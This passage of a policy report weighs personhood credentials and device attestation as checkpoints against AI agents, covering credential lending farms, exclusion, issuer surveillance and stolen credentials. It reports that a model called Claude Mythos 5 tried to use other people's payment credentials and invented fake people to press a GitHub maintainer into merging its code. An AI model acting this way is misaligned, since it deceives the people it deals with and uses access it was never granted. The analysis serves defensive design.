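People can also lend credentials for money. If sites don't limit how often a credential can verify an account, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. Limits make such farms harder to run than paid CAPTCHA-solving, because a worker can solve thousands of puzzles but has only one credential from each issuer. Getting a million accounts on a site with a strict limit would take about a million lenders.

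However, unlinkable use also helps the lenders, because somebody could rent out the same credential on 100 different sites without the sites or the issuer seeing the pattern. A site that forbids agents would also struggle to notice one after sign-up. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as round-the-clock account activity, which would bring back the passive check.

### Which checkpoint functions come back

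A checkpoint can block, slow, charge, signal or leave a record. Device attestation and personhood credentials restore some of these functions more than others.

| Function | Device attestation | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops agents without an accepted device | Stops agents without a credential, and banned people who try to return |
| Slow | Hardly | Mostly at enrolment |
| Charge | The price of a device | The price of a willing lender |
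| Signal | Only if the device asks its user to approve | Only if the wallet asks its holder to approve |
| Record | Shows that some device passed | Gives a pseudonym that the site can ban but can't trace |

Blocking improves the most, because it no longer depends on the agent's skill at puzzles. Claude Mythos 5 had no personhood credential when it tried to publish on PyPI. If PyPI had required one, the model would probably have had to abandon that route or steal a credential. Theft is a realistic worry, since the model tried to use other people's credentials for payment processors.

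The cap on accounts would have been even more relevant on GitHub. In 2024, Adler and colleagues described an AI agent creating fraudulent personas to infiltrate open-source projects, and called the scenario speculative. In July 2026, Mythos 5 invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting its code. With one account per credential, it would have needed a real person's credential for each person it invented. But a check at sign-up wouldn't have stopped the later agents that took over existing accounts.

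For oversight, the signal may be the most valuable of the five, but that depends on whether the wallet requires approval for each use. A wallet can ask for the holder's fingerprint every time and state what the credential is for. If an agent then tried to open an account its user hadn't requested, the user would get a message on their phone. The software would enforce the hand-over to the user, whatever the agent had learned to do at checkpoints. If the user has approved every use in advance, the agent continues without anyone seeing a message.

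A personhood credential is designed to leave only a weak record of who used it. If the Philadelphia police had required one for tips, they could have blocked further tips from the same holder after the false tip. But unlike an agent signature, the credential wouldn't have led them to Anthropic.

### People without an accepted credential

A site that requires a credential excludes everyone who can't get one. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to obtain or keep a credential. Visiting an Orb is a burden for people who live far from one. World Foundation also acknowledges that biometric systems can be inaccurate or biased and that some people can't use a given technology.

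The usual remedy is to accept several kinds of proof. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for sites that are otherwise open to the public, but they also explain that if an issuer accepts either an approved device or a solved CAPTCHA, an attacker will choose whichever is easier. The token then provides little more protection than the CAPTCHA against an agent that solves nearly every puzzle.

Another remedy is to keep credentials optional. The European regulation makes wallets voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use one. Adler and colleagues think credentials are less likely to exclude people if sites use them for extra features and leave the basic service open. This protects people who have no credential, but agents can also get in without one, so a site should require credentials only for actions where one false account does serious harm.

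Credentials would remove a barrier for some users. A blind customer who can't solve a picture grid, for example, could approve a token on her phone instead, without having to prove her disability.

### Issuer power and surveillance

An issuer of credentials can refuse them, withdraw them, or create false ones for its own use. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source code and a choice of issuers. They also caution that attaching a cryptocurrency to a credential can complicate the issuer's relationship with its users. World has such a currency. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that proceeds from the token sale will help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

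World also has an unusual link to the industry that creates the need for it. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and runs OpenAI, which sells agents. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at or with OpenAI, although the paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID. Altman's interest is a good reason not to let one issuer become unavoidable, though it doesn't weaken the cryptography.

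Users can also lose a credential because of its issuer's legal problems. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Yoti, a private identity company, withdrew its app after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would no longer get updates. An appeal could bring the app back.

Having more issuers reduces this dependence but can make people easier to track. Suppose a site asks each visitor for a token from each of ten issuers. The site can sort visitors by which tokens they supply, giving as many as $2^{10}=1{,}024$ groups. With that many groups, a million visitors would average fewer than 1,000 per group, and someone with a rare combination could be the only person in theirs. Davidson and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how many issuers they use for each site. To keep a small set of issuers in check, they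 suggest shared governance of who may issue tokens, or attestation by a group of organisations instead of one.

A dishonest issuer could also mark tokens. One hidden bit, set to 1 for a single person and 0 for everyone else, would be enough to track that person. The issuer could also try giving one person a special key, but browsers can guard against this by checking that everyone receives the same key. Unlinkable tokens and pseudonyms do not stop ordinary tracking through cookies, browser fingerprints and network addresses. A site might also ask users to upload a passport on the pretext of renewing the credential.

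### Sold and stolen credentials

A market in personhood credentials would probably develop, as markets in phone numbers and solved CAPTCHAs did. Short expiry dates limit how long a stolen credential works. If credentials last 30 days and a thief steals one at a random point, it works for another 15 days on average. Cutting the period to one day reduces this to 12 hours, but honest holders would then have to renew every day. Short expiry dates do little to stop people who willingly lend their credentials, because they can renew and lend again.

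Recovery involves a similar trade-off. Stealing a credential is less worthwhile if its owner can quickly cancel and replace it. But as Adler and colleagues point out, if replacements are too easy to get, it is harder for the issuer to limit each person to one credential.

World Foundation proposes checking for presence and continuity before risky actions, such as recovering an account or changing where money goes. A bank could ask for a fresh liveness check and tie the result to that one transaction. This would stop an agent that had borrowed the credential but couldn't fake the check. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already imitate faces and voices well enough to fool some remote checks, so phone-camera presence checks may become less effective over time, much as CAPTCHAs did.
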